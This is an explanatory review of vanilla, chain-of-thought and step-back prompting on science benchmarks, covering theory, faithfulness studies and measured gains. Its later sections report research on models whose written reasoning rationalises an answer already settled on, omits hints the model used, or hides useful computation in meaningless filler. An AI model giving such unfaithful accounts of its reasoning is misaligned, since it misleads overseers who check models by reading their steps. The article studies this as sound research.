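# Vanilla, chain-of-thought and step-back prompting compared on scientific reasoning tasks

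## What do vanilla, chain-of-thought and step-back prompts ask a model to do?

Vanilla, chain-of-thought and step-back prompting are three ways of asking a large language model a question. A vanilla prompt contains only the question, with no instruction about how to reason. A chain-of-thought prompt gets the model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. Step-back prompting gets the model to first state the general principles behind the question, then use them to answer it. Researchers compare the three by giving a model the same exam questions with each type of prompt and counting the correct answers.

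Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced chain-of-thought prompting in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They showed models a few solved problems with the working written out. Within months, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) replaced the solved problems with one sentence, "Let's think step by step", in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. Zheng, Mishra and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind introduced step-back prompting in *Take a Step Back*, arguing that the details in a question can lead a model away from the principle needed to answer it.

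### From prompt to answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A typical vocabulary contains 50,000 to 200,000 tokens (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). Given a prompt x and the tokens y₁, …, yₙ already in the reply, the model computes p(yₙ₊₁ | x, y₁, …, yₙ), the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. It adds one token to the reply and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete.

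Greedy decoding, the simplest way to pick a token, always takes the most probable one. The same prompt then gives the same reply, so Kojima and colleagues could treat their results from prompts without solved examples as deterministic. A model can also draw the token at random according to the probabilities. The temperature setting controls how random the draw is, and lower values favour the most probable tokens, as *Evaluating GPT- and Reasoning-based Large Language Models on Physics Olympiad Problems* (2025) explains. Because repeated runs with random draws can give different answers, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues put each question to each model 25 times per prompt in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (2025).

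In this loop, a prompt can affect an answer in two ways. Its wording shifts the probabilities of the tokens that follow, and it can lead the model to write text that becomes input for the rest of the reply. The model's parameters, the numbers learned in training, stay the same.

A prompt may also contain solved examples. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which presented OpenAI's GPT-3, defined a zero-shot prompt as one with an instruction and no examples, a one-shot prompt as one with a single example, and a few-shot prompt as one with several, typically 10 to 100. Later papers used "few-shot" more loosely. Wei and colleagues used eight examples for most of their tests, and Zheng and colleagues settled on one but still called it "few-shot".

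The usual score is accuracy, the share of questions that the model answers correctly. Differences in accuracy are measured in percentage points, so a rise from 60% to 66% is a gain of 6 points, although it is also a relative increase of 10%. Papers often write points with a percent sign, as Zheng and colleagues did when they reported a rise from 66.4% to 73.2% in physics as 7%. A gain is the accuracy with the tested prompt minus the accuracy with a baseline prompt, so the choice of baseline can change it as much as the choice of prompt.

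### One question under each prompt

Zheng and colleagues illustrated their method with a high-school physics question from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. If the temperature of an ideal gas doubles and its volume grows eightfold, what happens to the pressure? The options are that it falls by a factor of 16, 4 or 2, or rises by a factor of 4.

The ideal gas law is PV = nRT, where P is the pressure, V the volume, n the amount of gas, R a constant and T the absolute temperature. Solving for pressure gives P = nRT/V. If T doubles and V increases eightfold, the new pressure is nR(2T)/(8V), a quarter of the original, so the correct option is a decrease by a factor of 4.

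| Prompt | What accompanies the question | A plausible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | Nothing | Either a bare option or a short explanation with an option |
| Direct-answer | "Answer directly without any explanation or thinking. Just provide the answer." (wording from Meincke and colleagues) | It falls by a factor of 4. |
| Chain-of-thought, zero-shot | "Let's think step by step." | P = nRT/V. Doubling T doubles P. Eight times the volume divides P by 8. 2/8 = 1/4, so P falls by a factor of 4. |
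| Chain-of-thought, few-shot | Other problems with full worked solutions, placed before the question | A solution laid out like the ones in the examples |
| Step-back, stage one | An instruction to "extract the Physics/Chemistry concepts and principles involved", with an example | Ideal gas law: PV = nRT |
| Step-back, stage two | The principles from stage one and "Solve the problem step by step by following the principles" | P(8V) = nR(2T), so P = nR(2T)/(8V), a fall by a factor of 4 |

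With the direct-answer prompt, a reader sees only the chosen option and has to guess what mistake led to it. The model could have reached the fall by a factor of 16 by multiplying 2 by 8, or the rise by a factor of 4 by turning the fraction upside down.

A vanilla prompt leaves the form of the reply open, which can affect the answer. Zheng and colleagues printed a baseline reply in which PaLM-2L, a Google model from 2023, got the gas question wrong. The reply said the pressure would fall by a factor of 16, quoted the ideal gas law correctly, then repeated the wrong figure, so the model had the right principle but misapplied it. It also chose its option before explaining it. Each token depends only on the tokens before it, so the explanation could not have changed the choice. Zheng and colleagues picked this question to show their method succeeding, so it illustrates how such an error can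 arise but not how often.

Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to write its working before its answer, so the working can help or harm the answer. Suppose the model miswrites the rearranged law as P = nRV/T. Correct arithmetic then gives 8/2, a rise by a factor of 4, which is one of the options. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, observed that the models of their day could not correct such a slip, so a solution that went wrong rarely recovered. That is less true now. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, list self-checking and backtracking among the techniques of newer models.

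Step-back prompting can go wrong before any calculation starts. If stage one returns Boyle's law, which relates pressure to volume at constant temperature, stage two will conclude that the pressure falls by a factor of 8, which is not one of the options. Zheng and colleagues give a real case in which two spheres with charges of +5e and −6e touch, where e is the charge of a proton, and the model had to work out which charges they could carry afterwards. The model listed the conservation of charge but left out the rule that charge comes in whole multiples of e, so it accepted +1.5e and −2.5e as a possible outcome.

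The stage-two instruction contains the words "step by step", so step-back prompting, at least in this form, is a chain-of-thought prompt that starts from a list of principles. Its gain over a vanilla prompt therefore combines the effects of the principles and the written steps. Separating them requires a comparison with chain-of-thought, preferably few-shot, because the step-back prompts also included a solved example. Chain-of-thought prompting can also use two stages, since Kojima and colleagues called the model first for the reasoning and then for a cleanly formatted answer. For grade-school mathematics, Zheng and colleagues dropped the separate first stage of step-back prompting and put the principles into a single worked example.

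### What counts as the baseline

Published comparisons use both vanilla and direct-answer prompts as the plain condition. Neither asks for reasoning, but a model given a vanilla prompt can still write out its working, while a direct-answer prompt forbids this or leaves no room for it.

The original chain-of-thought experiments used a direct-answer baseline. Wei and colleagues showed the model solved examples that contained only the final answers, and the model copied the format. Kojima and colleagues ended their zero-shot baseline with a phrase such as "The answer is", which prompts the model to answer immediately. The original scoring of MMLU was stricter. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, ended each prompt with "Answer:" and took whichever of the letters A to D the model rated most probable, so the model could not write out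 any reasoning.

In the step-back paper, Zheng and colleagues' baseline prompt told the model that it was an expert whose task was to solve the question, and left the form of the reply open. Their one-shot baseline for physics also included a solved example showing how to calculate the work needed to move an electric charge, so it resembles a chain-of-thought prompt more than the direct-answer baseline of Wei and colleagues.

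Papers do not use these labels consistently. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) uses "vanilla" for a prompt where the answer options are scored by their probability, which is the strictest kind of direct-answer prompt. Li and colleagues use "vanilla" for models without special training in reasoning, whatever the prompt. Meincke and colleagues tested both conditions separately. Their "direct" prompt is the one in the table above, and their "default" prompt adds nothing to the question and omits even the instruction on how to format the answer.

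Direct-answer prompts also differ in how strictly they enforce a direct answer. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) distinguish a requested baseline from a forced one. In the requested baseline, the evaluator asks for the answer alone. In the forced baseline, the evaluator supplies the first words of the reply and cuts the model off after at most 16 more tokens. For the gas question, a forced reply might begin with "The pressure" and have room for a few more words. Ariel and colleagues separate the two baselines because some models write out their working even when told not to. Of the 20 published comparisons they examined, only four constrained the direct answer.

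### Reasoning models

A reasoning model is trained to write a long passage of reasoning before its answer, whether or not the prompt asks for one. Li and colleagues name OpenAI's o-series and DeepSeek-R1 as examples. Some reasoning models have a "reasoning effort" setting that limits the length of the passage. For OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, the high setting cost about 5.8 times as much per question as the low one.

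A reasoning model already works through a derivation when given a vanilla prompt on the gas question, so "think step by step" requests something that would happen anyway. The term "reasoning model" describes how a model was trained, so a non-reasoning model may still explain its answer in reply to a vanilla prompt. Meincke and colleagues classed o3-mini, o4-mini and Gemini Flash 2.5 as reasoning models, and GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, among others, as non-reasoning models. The experiments that introduced chain-of-thought and step-back prompting used only non-reasoning models. By November 2026, according to Ariel and colleagues, three leading developers had made reasoning the default in their flagship models and removed the option to turn it off.

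### What a scientific reasoning task involves

The gas question requires the model to recall a law, to recognize that the ideal gas law applies and Boyle's law does not, and to calculate with it. A model can succeed at one of these steps and fail at another. Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-3 could state the rule for the order of arithmetic operations and still complete (1 + 1) × 2 with 3. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SCIBENCH*, give a harder example, which asks for the ratio of the energy that a hot body radiates at two wavelengths. With a chain-of-thought prompt, GPT-4 wrote the correct formula but calculated 4.39 × 10⁻¹⁶ instead of 2.10 × 10⁻¹⁶.

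Questions also differ in how much recall and reasoning they need. In one problem from Li and colleagues' collection, the solver is given 49 grams of potassium chlorate and has to balance a reaction, calculate how much oxygen it releases and identify a metal from its description. In another, the solver has to pick which of four molecules has a particular symmetry, and can do so by elimination if they know the shapes. The first problem has more steps for a prompt to draw out in writing.

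Some scientific tasks depend on inference from premises or data, with little or no calculation. In deductive reasoning, as *From Efficiency to Adaptivity* (2025) defines it, each step follows logically from the premises and earlier steps, as in the gas derivation. Inductive reasoning goes from cases to a rule. For example, if the pressure halves each time the volume doubles, we may infer that their product is constant, though the next reading could prove otherwise. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025) calls deduction deterministic and induction probabilistic. Causal reasoning looks for the cause of a change, such as whether the pressure in a tank rose because the sun heated it or because someone pumped in more gas. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, test inductive, deductive, causal and scientific reasoning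 separately. With step-back prompting, the principle a model should state first is obvious when a named law governs the question. It is less clear when the answer has to come from a table of readings, so a result on one kind of task may not carry over to another.

### The tests

Most of the evidence comes from a handful of question sets, or benchmarks. MMLU has four-option questions in 57 subjects. Two of its parts appear repeatedly in these studies: high-school physics (151 questions) and high-school chemistry (203). GPQA Diamond has 198 doctoral-level, four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, the hardest of a set of 448. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) explains that a question qualified for Diamond if both expert checkers answered it correctly and most skilled non-experts got it wrong. Guessing scores about 25% on either benchmark.

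SciBench, by Wang and colleagues, has 869 problems from ten college textbooks in physics, chemistry and mathematics. The answers are numbers, with no options to choose from, so lucky guesses are rare. GSM8K, by Cobbe and colleagues, has grade-school word problems that people wrote for the dataset, each taking two to eight steps, with 1,319 in the test set. It tests arithmetic rather than science, but the early work on all these prompts relied on it. Larger tests can measure smaller differences, since one question is worth about two-thirds of a percentage point on the physics test and less than a tenth of a percentage point on GSM8K.

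## Why can writing out the steps change a model's answer?

With a chain-of-thought prompt, a model produces its reply in two stages. It draws a passage of reasoning r from p(r | x), the probability of each possible passage given the prompt x. It then draws the answer y from p(y | x, r), which depends on the prompt and on the passage it has just written. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, write the two stages as a product:

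p(y, r | x) = p(r | x) × p(y | x, r)

Adding this up over every passage the model could write gives the overall chance of an answer:

p(y | x) = Σᵣ p(r | x) × p(y | x, r)

Suppose, using invented figures, that the model writes a correct derivation for the gas question 80% of the time, and picks the correct option after 95% of the correct derivations and 10% of the faulty ones. Its accuracy is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.78. Writing out the steps therefore raises accuracy by 18 percentage points if the model is right 60% of the time with a direct-answer prompt, but lowers it by 7 points if the model is right 85% of the time with that prompt. The steps help only when producing a good derivation and reading the answer off it is easier for the model than answering directly.

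Writing out the steps often makes a problem easier because the model does not have to produce the whole derivation at once. Once it has written "P = nR(2T)/(8V)", the next step only requires dividing 2 by 8.

### What one pass through the network can compute

Almost all large language models are transformers, networks that process text through a fixed stack of layers. One run through the stack, called a forward pass, produces one token. Each layer works only on the output of the layer below, so the number of layers limits how many operations in a pass can depend on one another. A longer prompt gives each layer more text to work on but adds no layers. Each token the model writes is fed back in for another pass, so a 200-token reply takes 200 passes in sequence. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a single pass as a shallow circuit and a chain of thought as the only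 way to make the computation deeper.

Theorists have worked out how much this matters. They treat a transformer as a machine that accepts or rejects strings of length n, hold the number of layers fixed, and ask which problems it can solve as n grows. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey the results:

| Intermediate tokens allowed | Problems a transformer can solve |
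|---|---|
| None | Only those in TC⁰, the class that circuits of fixed depth can solve by combining AND, OR, NOT and majority votes |
| About log n | Still only those in TC⁰ |
| About n | All that a computer can solve in time proportional to n, and none that need more than about n² |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly those that a computer can solve in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Anything that a computer can solve at all |

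The results assume numerical precision that grows with log n, and the rows for n and polynomial chains also assume a simplified attention mechanism. They also leave a gap, because nobody has proved that polynomial time contains problems outside TC⁰, although most theorists believe it does. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) lists firmer results for a weaker type of transformer. Multiplying, finding a median, and telling whether a string contains an odd number of ones each take that transformer a number of steps proportional to the length of the input.

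He et al. tested the idea on a task where theory predicts that one pass will do no better than guessing on long inputs. The model has to combine a sequence of rotations drawn from a set of 60, so guessing scores 1.7%. Small transformers trained to write down the running result got every sequence right, up to 128 rotations. When the researchers replaced the written results with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%. Models trained without writing out the steps needed more layers to handle longer sequences. Accuracy collapsed at 16 rotations with two layers and at 64 with four, while an eight-layer model still scored 88.6% at 64.

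These theorems concern inputs that grow without limit. A physics question has a fixed length and may need only three or four dependent operations, which a network with dozens of layers could in principle fit into one pass. So the theory does not imply that the gas question needs written steps. In practice, large models can fit far fewer operations into one pass than the small specialised ones. When He and colleagues described the rotations in ordinary language, Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model, scored 62% on four rotations with its full reasoning. Without the reasoning, no Qwen3 model they tested scored above 3%.

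### Reasoning as a Markov chain

In *When does Chain-of-Thought Help*, Wang, Dong and Lei (2026) study which questions benefit from a chain of thought by modeling reasoning as a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one. A problem starts in some state x₀ and goes through T operations. Each operation has a table P⁽ᵗ⁾ with the probability of moving from any state to any other. Multiplying the tables gives Q, the probability of each final state given the starting one.

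In their model, the prompt contains n worked examples that all go through the same operations. A direct example shows only the start and the end, while a chain-of-thought example shows every state in between. Either way, the model counts what followed what and picks the most frequent outcome. The analysis assumes that:

- there is a finite number of states, and every one of them turns up often enough to be counted;
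- the most probable outcome always beats the runner-up by some margin;
- taking the most probable move at each step leads to the most probable final state.

How much the intermediate states help depends partly on whether the steps share a rule, which Wang, Dong and Lei call transition alignment. If all T steps apply the same rule, each example provides T observations of it, and the number of examples needed falls roughly as 1/T. If every step has its own rule, the observations cannot be pooled, and the number needed rises slowly with T.

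The other factor is noise. The number of examples needed grows as one over the square of the margin, and margins usually shrink when noisy steps are chained together. Suppose there are two states and each step lands on the more likely one 80% of the time. The margin is 0.6 for one step and 0.36 for two steps combined, so counting from start to end takes about 2.8 times as many examples as counting single steps. At 70%, the margins are 0.4 and 0.16, and it takes 6.25 times as many. The effect can also reverse when the steps are unequal. Wang, Dong and Lei give a case where the smallest single-step margin is 0.2 but the combined margin is 0.28, which favours the direct examples.

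Tests of the predictions used made-up arithmetic rules, repeated modular addition, and questions that ask for "the X-th largest city in the Y-th largest state". Some of the city questions ranked cities and states by the same measure, either population or area, and others used a different measure for each. Chain-of-thought examples helped in all three tests, and helped more when both steps used the same rule.

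The prediction is less encouraging for science questions, because a typical problem requires a different law at each step. But the analysis covers only what a model can learn from worked examples. It leaves out zero-shot prompts, what the model already knows from training, and mistakes the model makes in its own steps.

### How errors accumulate

Those slips work against the benefit of extra passes. Suppose a solution takes ten steps, the model gets each one right with probability 0.95, and the errors are independent. The probability that all ten steps are right is 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60, and with twenty steps it drops to 0.36. A model that could answer the question directly with 70% accuracy would do worse by writing out ten such steps, unless enough faulty chains still ended in the right answer.

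Real errors are correlated. One misread question can spoil five steps, so the errors are concentrated in fewer solutions and more than 60% of solutions contain no errors. Self-correction has a larger effect on the success rate. If the model notices and repairs half of its errors before they spread, each step is effectively right with probability 0.975, and ten steps succeed 78% of the time. If it repairs four-fifths of them, ten steps succeed 90% of the time. *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (2025) likewise argues that an error becomes almost certain as a computation grows longer, so a model has to detect and fix errors to keep going. Its training method corrupts the model's internal state so that the model learns to do this.

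*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) tested four ordinary open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Phi-4, on 15,200 solutions and 27,568 altered continuations. The models mostly failed to notice their mistakes while writing. Even when told where the error was, they solved fewer than 40% of the problems. Inserting a statement of low confidence did steer them away from the faulty path, so the weakness was more in detecting errors than in repairing them. Research reviewed in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also finds that asking a model to review its answer in a follow-up turn does not work reliably without outside feedback. For models like these, 60% is a reasonable first estimate, but it is probably too pessimistic for reasoning models, which often go back and check their work.

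### Altering the reasoning

If the written steps cause the answer, changing the steps should change the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), using a 175-billion-parameter model and eight multiple-choice tests. They collected 100 passages of reasoning per question, cut each passage off after every sentence in turn, and asked the model for an answer at each point. Separately, they had another model rewrite one sentence to contain a mistake, and the original model continued from there.

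Their reliance score is 0 if the answer never changes, and rises the more often and the later in the passage an alteration changes it. Six of the eight tests show the pattern:

| Test | Accuracy without steps | Accuracy with steps | Reliance, steps cut off | Reliance, mistake added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
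| MMLU | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 88% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On the three science tests, writing out the steps changed the final answer less than 10% of the time, compared with more than 60% for algebra. The steps made little difference in science because the model could already answer most of the questions without them. On LogiQA, the steps often changed the answer, but accuracy rose by only one point. Larger models also relied less on the steps. On seven of the eight tests, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter one did.

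Results differ for harder questions and newer models. He and colleagues replaced the reasoning of four open reasoning models with filler and made them answer immediately. Accuracy fell by 52 to 60 points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. On the 2024 AIME, a harder mathematics contest, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 points. When the researchers kept the first 25%, 50% or 75% of its reasoning on that contest, accuracy was 13%, 33% and 60%, respectively. These figures are close to how often the kept part already contained the answer, which was 16%, 38% and 68% of the time. Shuffling the sentences barely changed accuracy because the sentence with the answer was still there, but shuffling the individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as deleting all the reasoning.

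Experiments that corrupt a model's written reasoning share a problem, because the model may simply copy an answer that it finds in the text. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) gave Qwen 2.5-3B correct steps followed by a wrong final answer. The model adopted the wrong answer 63% of the time when the experimenters had supplied the steps and 69% when the model had written them itself. So a large effect from corrupting a passage may come from its last line alone.

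In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave a model questions that required it to look up two to six linked facts about made-up names and write down each intermediate name. For each step, they ran the model on a version of the question with one fact changed and saved the network's internal values at the point where it wrote the resulting name. They then inserted those values into the original run, without editing its text, and checked whether the final answer switched to the one that the changed fact implied.

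Qwen3-4B's answer switched 76.9% of the time, while inserting the values at a random place switched it only 11.3% of the time. Rewriting the name in the text, which is the usual test, switched it 88.2% of the time on the same questions. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B averaged 54.8%, falling from 68.4% with two lookups to 29.7% with six. The questions were artificial and both models were small and from one family, but the results suggest that the answer depends mostly on the written steps when the model is competent at the task, and that the usual test overstates this dependence.

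### Invalid examples and meaningless filler

Solved examples can help even when their reasoning is invalid. Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, rewrote the examples for GSM8K so that the steps no longer led to the answer. One problem gives Leah 32 chocolates and her sister 42, and asks how many remain after they eat 35. The altered solution first calculates that the sister has 10 more than Leah, which is true but useless, and later uses an unexplained 6.

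text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time, scored 15.4% with answer-only examples, 48.5% with examples that had valid steps, 39.5% with invalid steps, and 11.0% with steps unrelated to the question. When it got a problem right after seeing invalid examples, its own steps were almost always sound. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) found much the same on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied, difficult tasks. The examples seem mainly to have prompted the model to write relevant steps in a sensible order, and it could already do the arithmetic. That explains why "Let's think step by step" can work without any examples. These results don't show that errors in the model's own steps are harmless, because the invalid steps were in the prompt.

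To test whether the extra passes through the model were enough to explain the gain, Lanham and colleagues (2023) replaced the reasoning steps with rows of dots. They found no improvement on any of the eight tests, but this no longer holds for every model. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) put dots, counting sequences or the alphabet between the question and the answer. On small systems of equations, accuracy rose from 31% to 61% for DeepSeek V3 and from 18% to 36% for Kimi K2. Accuracy improved much less when the task was to add two remembered facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, rising from 21% to 24% for DeepSeek V3. Filler placed before the question had no effect.

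Brauer and colleagues then looked inside the network and found the intermediate values at the positions of the dots. In the addition task, the two facts appeared there, and their sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the researchers moved the stored values for the dots from one question to another, the second model run shifted towards the first question's answer. With 100 dots, it gave that answer in 13% of cases.

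This is compatible with the theory, because the dots are the same whatever the question, so the network cannot write a result into one and read it back as text. It can only spread the work of a single pass over more positions. He and colleagues describe filler as adding width without adding depth, which helps with operations that can run in parallel. Long sequences of dependent steps still need written results, and filler did not help on their rotation task. However, some models can now do useful intermediate work that a reader cannot see in the output.

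### When the answer comes first

A model may also lean towards an answer before it writes anything, and its reasoning may then follow that leaning. Wan and colleagues measured the leaning by the probability a model gave each option when answering directly, and counted a strong preference for one option as a strong belief. When Mistral-7B had a strong belief about a question in CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, its answer tended to stay right or stay wrong after reasoning. The reasoning on those questions was shorter, with more support for the favoured option and less work to rule out the others. The prior belief also affected how the model then chose an answer from what it had written.

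This may be part of why the gains were uneven. Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 22% to 34% on AQuA but fell from 71% to 69% on CommonsenseQA. But the evidence is correlational, and an easy question would also lead to both a confident first guess and a short explanation that agrees with it.

Other researchers have trained small classifiers, called probes, on a model's internal values from before it starts to write. *Knowing Before Saying* (Afzal, Chechik and colleagues, 2025) used a probe to predict whether Llama-3.1-8B would solve a mathematics problem with chain-of-thought. The probe was right 60% to 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier given only the text of the question was right 54% to 69% of the time, so much of the probe's accuracy may come from how hard the question looks. Predicting whether the model will succeed is also a weaker result than reading the answer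 from its internal values would be.

Evidence that models sometimes settle on an answer before writing out the steps is stronger for decisions than for calculations. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied reasoning models choosing whether to call an outside tool. They could predict the choice from the model's internal values, sometimes before it wrote its first word of reasoning. Pushing those values in the opposite direction flipped the choice in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test, and the model often wrote reasons for its new choice. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports little success in changing a reasoning model's answers with a similar intervention, though the answers could sometimes be predicted in advance.

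*Reasoning Theater* (2026) compared how early a probe could identify a model's final answer with how early a reader of the text could. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was large on MMLU, at 0.417, and close to zero on GPQA Diamond, at 0.012. The model had its answer early on MMLU, the easier exam, and kept writing, while on GPQA's doctoral-level questions the answer developed in the text as the model worked. Long reasoning can include both a phase where the answer develops and a phase where the model keeps writing after reaching it. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models often settle on an answer in a single step, well before they stop writing. Ending the reasoning at that point shortened it by up to 55% with almost no loss of accuracy.

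### Checking a model by reading its steps

When a model cannot solve a question in one pass, the steps it writes out produce the answer. On easier questions, the steps are partly an explanation of an answer the model has already settled on. A single passage can work out the answer and then go on to explain it, and a reader cannot reliably tell where the explanation begins.

Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes an explanation's plausibility to a reader from its faithfulness, or how well it reflects the process that produced the answer. A plausible but unfaithful explanation can give people more confidence in a model than it deserves. One common test of faithfulness plants a hint in the prompt and checks whether the reasoning mentions it. Brauer and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which the rate at which reasoning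 models mentioned hints they had used was often below 20%, though it was much higher in some settings. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that such omissions don't prove the reasoning is unfaithful, since it can leave out a hint much as a summary can leave out a detail.

A reader can check whether the answer is right by going through the law, the substitution and the arithmetic in the derivation. A sound derivation supports its conclusion even if the model's answer was fixed before it wrote the steps. The written steps are weaker evidence of why the model gave that answer, or of whether it would get a similar problem right. They are most informative on problems that are hard for that model and least informative on easy questions, where the explanation is likely to read smoothly whether or not the model used it. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane found their largest gap between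 the two tests, 20 points, on the shortest and easiest lookups.

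## On which kinds of task does chain-of-thought help?

Published effects of chain-of-thought prompting range from a loss to a gain of more than 60 percentage points. The large gains come mostly from tasks that require calculation or formal logic, and this pattern already appeared in the first experiments.

### The first experiments

In most of their arithmetic tests, Wei and colleagues put the same eight solved word problems before every question. They tested five families of models, and the largest model was PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. PaLM solved 17.9% of the GSM8K problems when the examples contained only answers, and 56.9% when they also included the solution steps. The previous best system, a GPT-3 model trained on such problems and paired with a second model that checked its solutions, had solved 55%.

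Chain-of-thought did not help small models or improve results on easy problems. Models with far fewer than 100 billion parameters wrote fluent but illogical steps and scored lower than with answer-only examples. On problems that need a single operation, scores fell or changed very little.

Wei and colleagues then altered the examples to find out what produced the gain. Examples with the reasoning after the answer did no better than answers alone. Those examples could still remind the model of relevant knowledge, so recalling that knowledge does not explain the gain. Examples with only an equation before the answer barely helped on GSM8K, but they did help on problems of one or two steps, where the model can take the equation directly from the question. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots did not help.

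They also read 50 of the wrong solutions by LaMDA, another Google model. In 46% of them, the reasoning was almost right apart from an arithmetic error, a misplaced symbol or a missing step. In the rest, the reasoning was based on a misunderstanding of the problem or made no sense.

Kojima and colleagues found that "Let's think step by step" raised the accuracy of text-davinci-002 from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems. Eight worked examples raised it to 93.0%. They scored most tests twice, drawing out the final answer once with a phrase suited to its format, such as a number or a letter, and once with "The answer is".

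| Test | Accuracy, phrase suited to the format | Gain | Accuracy, "The answer is" | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith (multi-step arithmetic) | 17.7% → 78.7% | +61.0 | 22.7% → 79.3% | +56.6 |
| GSM8K | 10.4% → 40.7% | +30.3 | 12.5% → 40.5% | +28.0 |
| Coin Flip (tracking four possible flips) | 12.8% → 91.4% | +78.6 | 53.8% → 87.8% | +34.0 |
| AddSub (easy arithmetic) | 72.2% → 69.6% | −2.6 | 77.0% → 74.7% | −2.3 |
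| CommonsenseQA | 68.8% → 64.6% | −4.2 | 72.6% → 64.0% | −8.6 |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no general knowledge) | 12.7% → 54.8% | +42.1 | 54.3% → 52.3% | −2.0 |

Accuracy rose on multi-step arithmetic and coin tracking with either phrase, but fell on easy arithmetic and commonsense questions. On StrategyQA, it rose 42 points with one phrase and fell 2 with the other. Guessing would score about 50% on StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions, so the 12.7% baseline probably means that the model often answered in a form the scoring could not use. If so, most of the 42-point gain comes from correcting a faulty baseline.

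### Gains by type of task

By 2024, researchers had tried chain-of-thought on hundreds of datasets. In *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) searched all 4,642 papers from three of that year's conferences. They found 110 papers that compared chain-of-thought with a direct-answer prompt on the same model and data, which gave 1,218 comparisons. When a paper tried several prompts of one kind, they used the best result. They excluded methods that use external tools or call the model several times.

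Chain-of-thought prompting raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 percentage points on symbolic and algorithmic tasks, such as sorting words, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. Across these three categories, average accuracy was 45.5% without chain-of-thought and 56.9% with it. On all other tasks, it was 56.1% without and 56.8% with. Sprague and colleagues do not count this 0.7-point gain as a success, because writing out the steps also takes more computation. A fair test would use the same amount of computation for direct answers, for example by combining the answers to several prompts.

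Their mathematics category includes physics questions, so it contains part of the evidence on science. ScienceQA, a multiple-choice test covering the natural and social sciences, was one of the few datasets outside the three categories to show a large gain. The results are not broken down by subject, so it is unclear which of its questions improved.

A collection of published results depends on what people chose to test, so Sprague and colleagues also ran their own experiments with 14 models and 20 datasets. They compared a zero-shot chain-of-thought prompt with a direct-answer prompt, and checked that the direct replies gave the answer almost immediately.

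| Category | Examples | Direct answer | Chain-of-thought | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | GSM8K, MATH (competition problems) | 22.6% | 50.2% | +27.6 |
| Symbolic | FOLIO (formal logic), BIG-Bench Hard | 45.2% | 56.1% | +10.9 |
| Knowledge | MMLU, ARC | 73.3% | 77.5% | +4.2 |
| Soft reasoning | Murder mysteries, law-school admission tests | 58.3% | 60.3% | +2.0 |
| Commonsense | CommonsenseQA | 74.8% | 75.7% | +0.9 |

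The largest single gain was on GSM8K, where Qwen 2 7B rose from 20.7% to 87.9%. The average gain on the mathematical tasks includes GPQA, on which all 14 models scored close to chance with either prompt. Without GPQA, the average rises to about 37 points.

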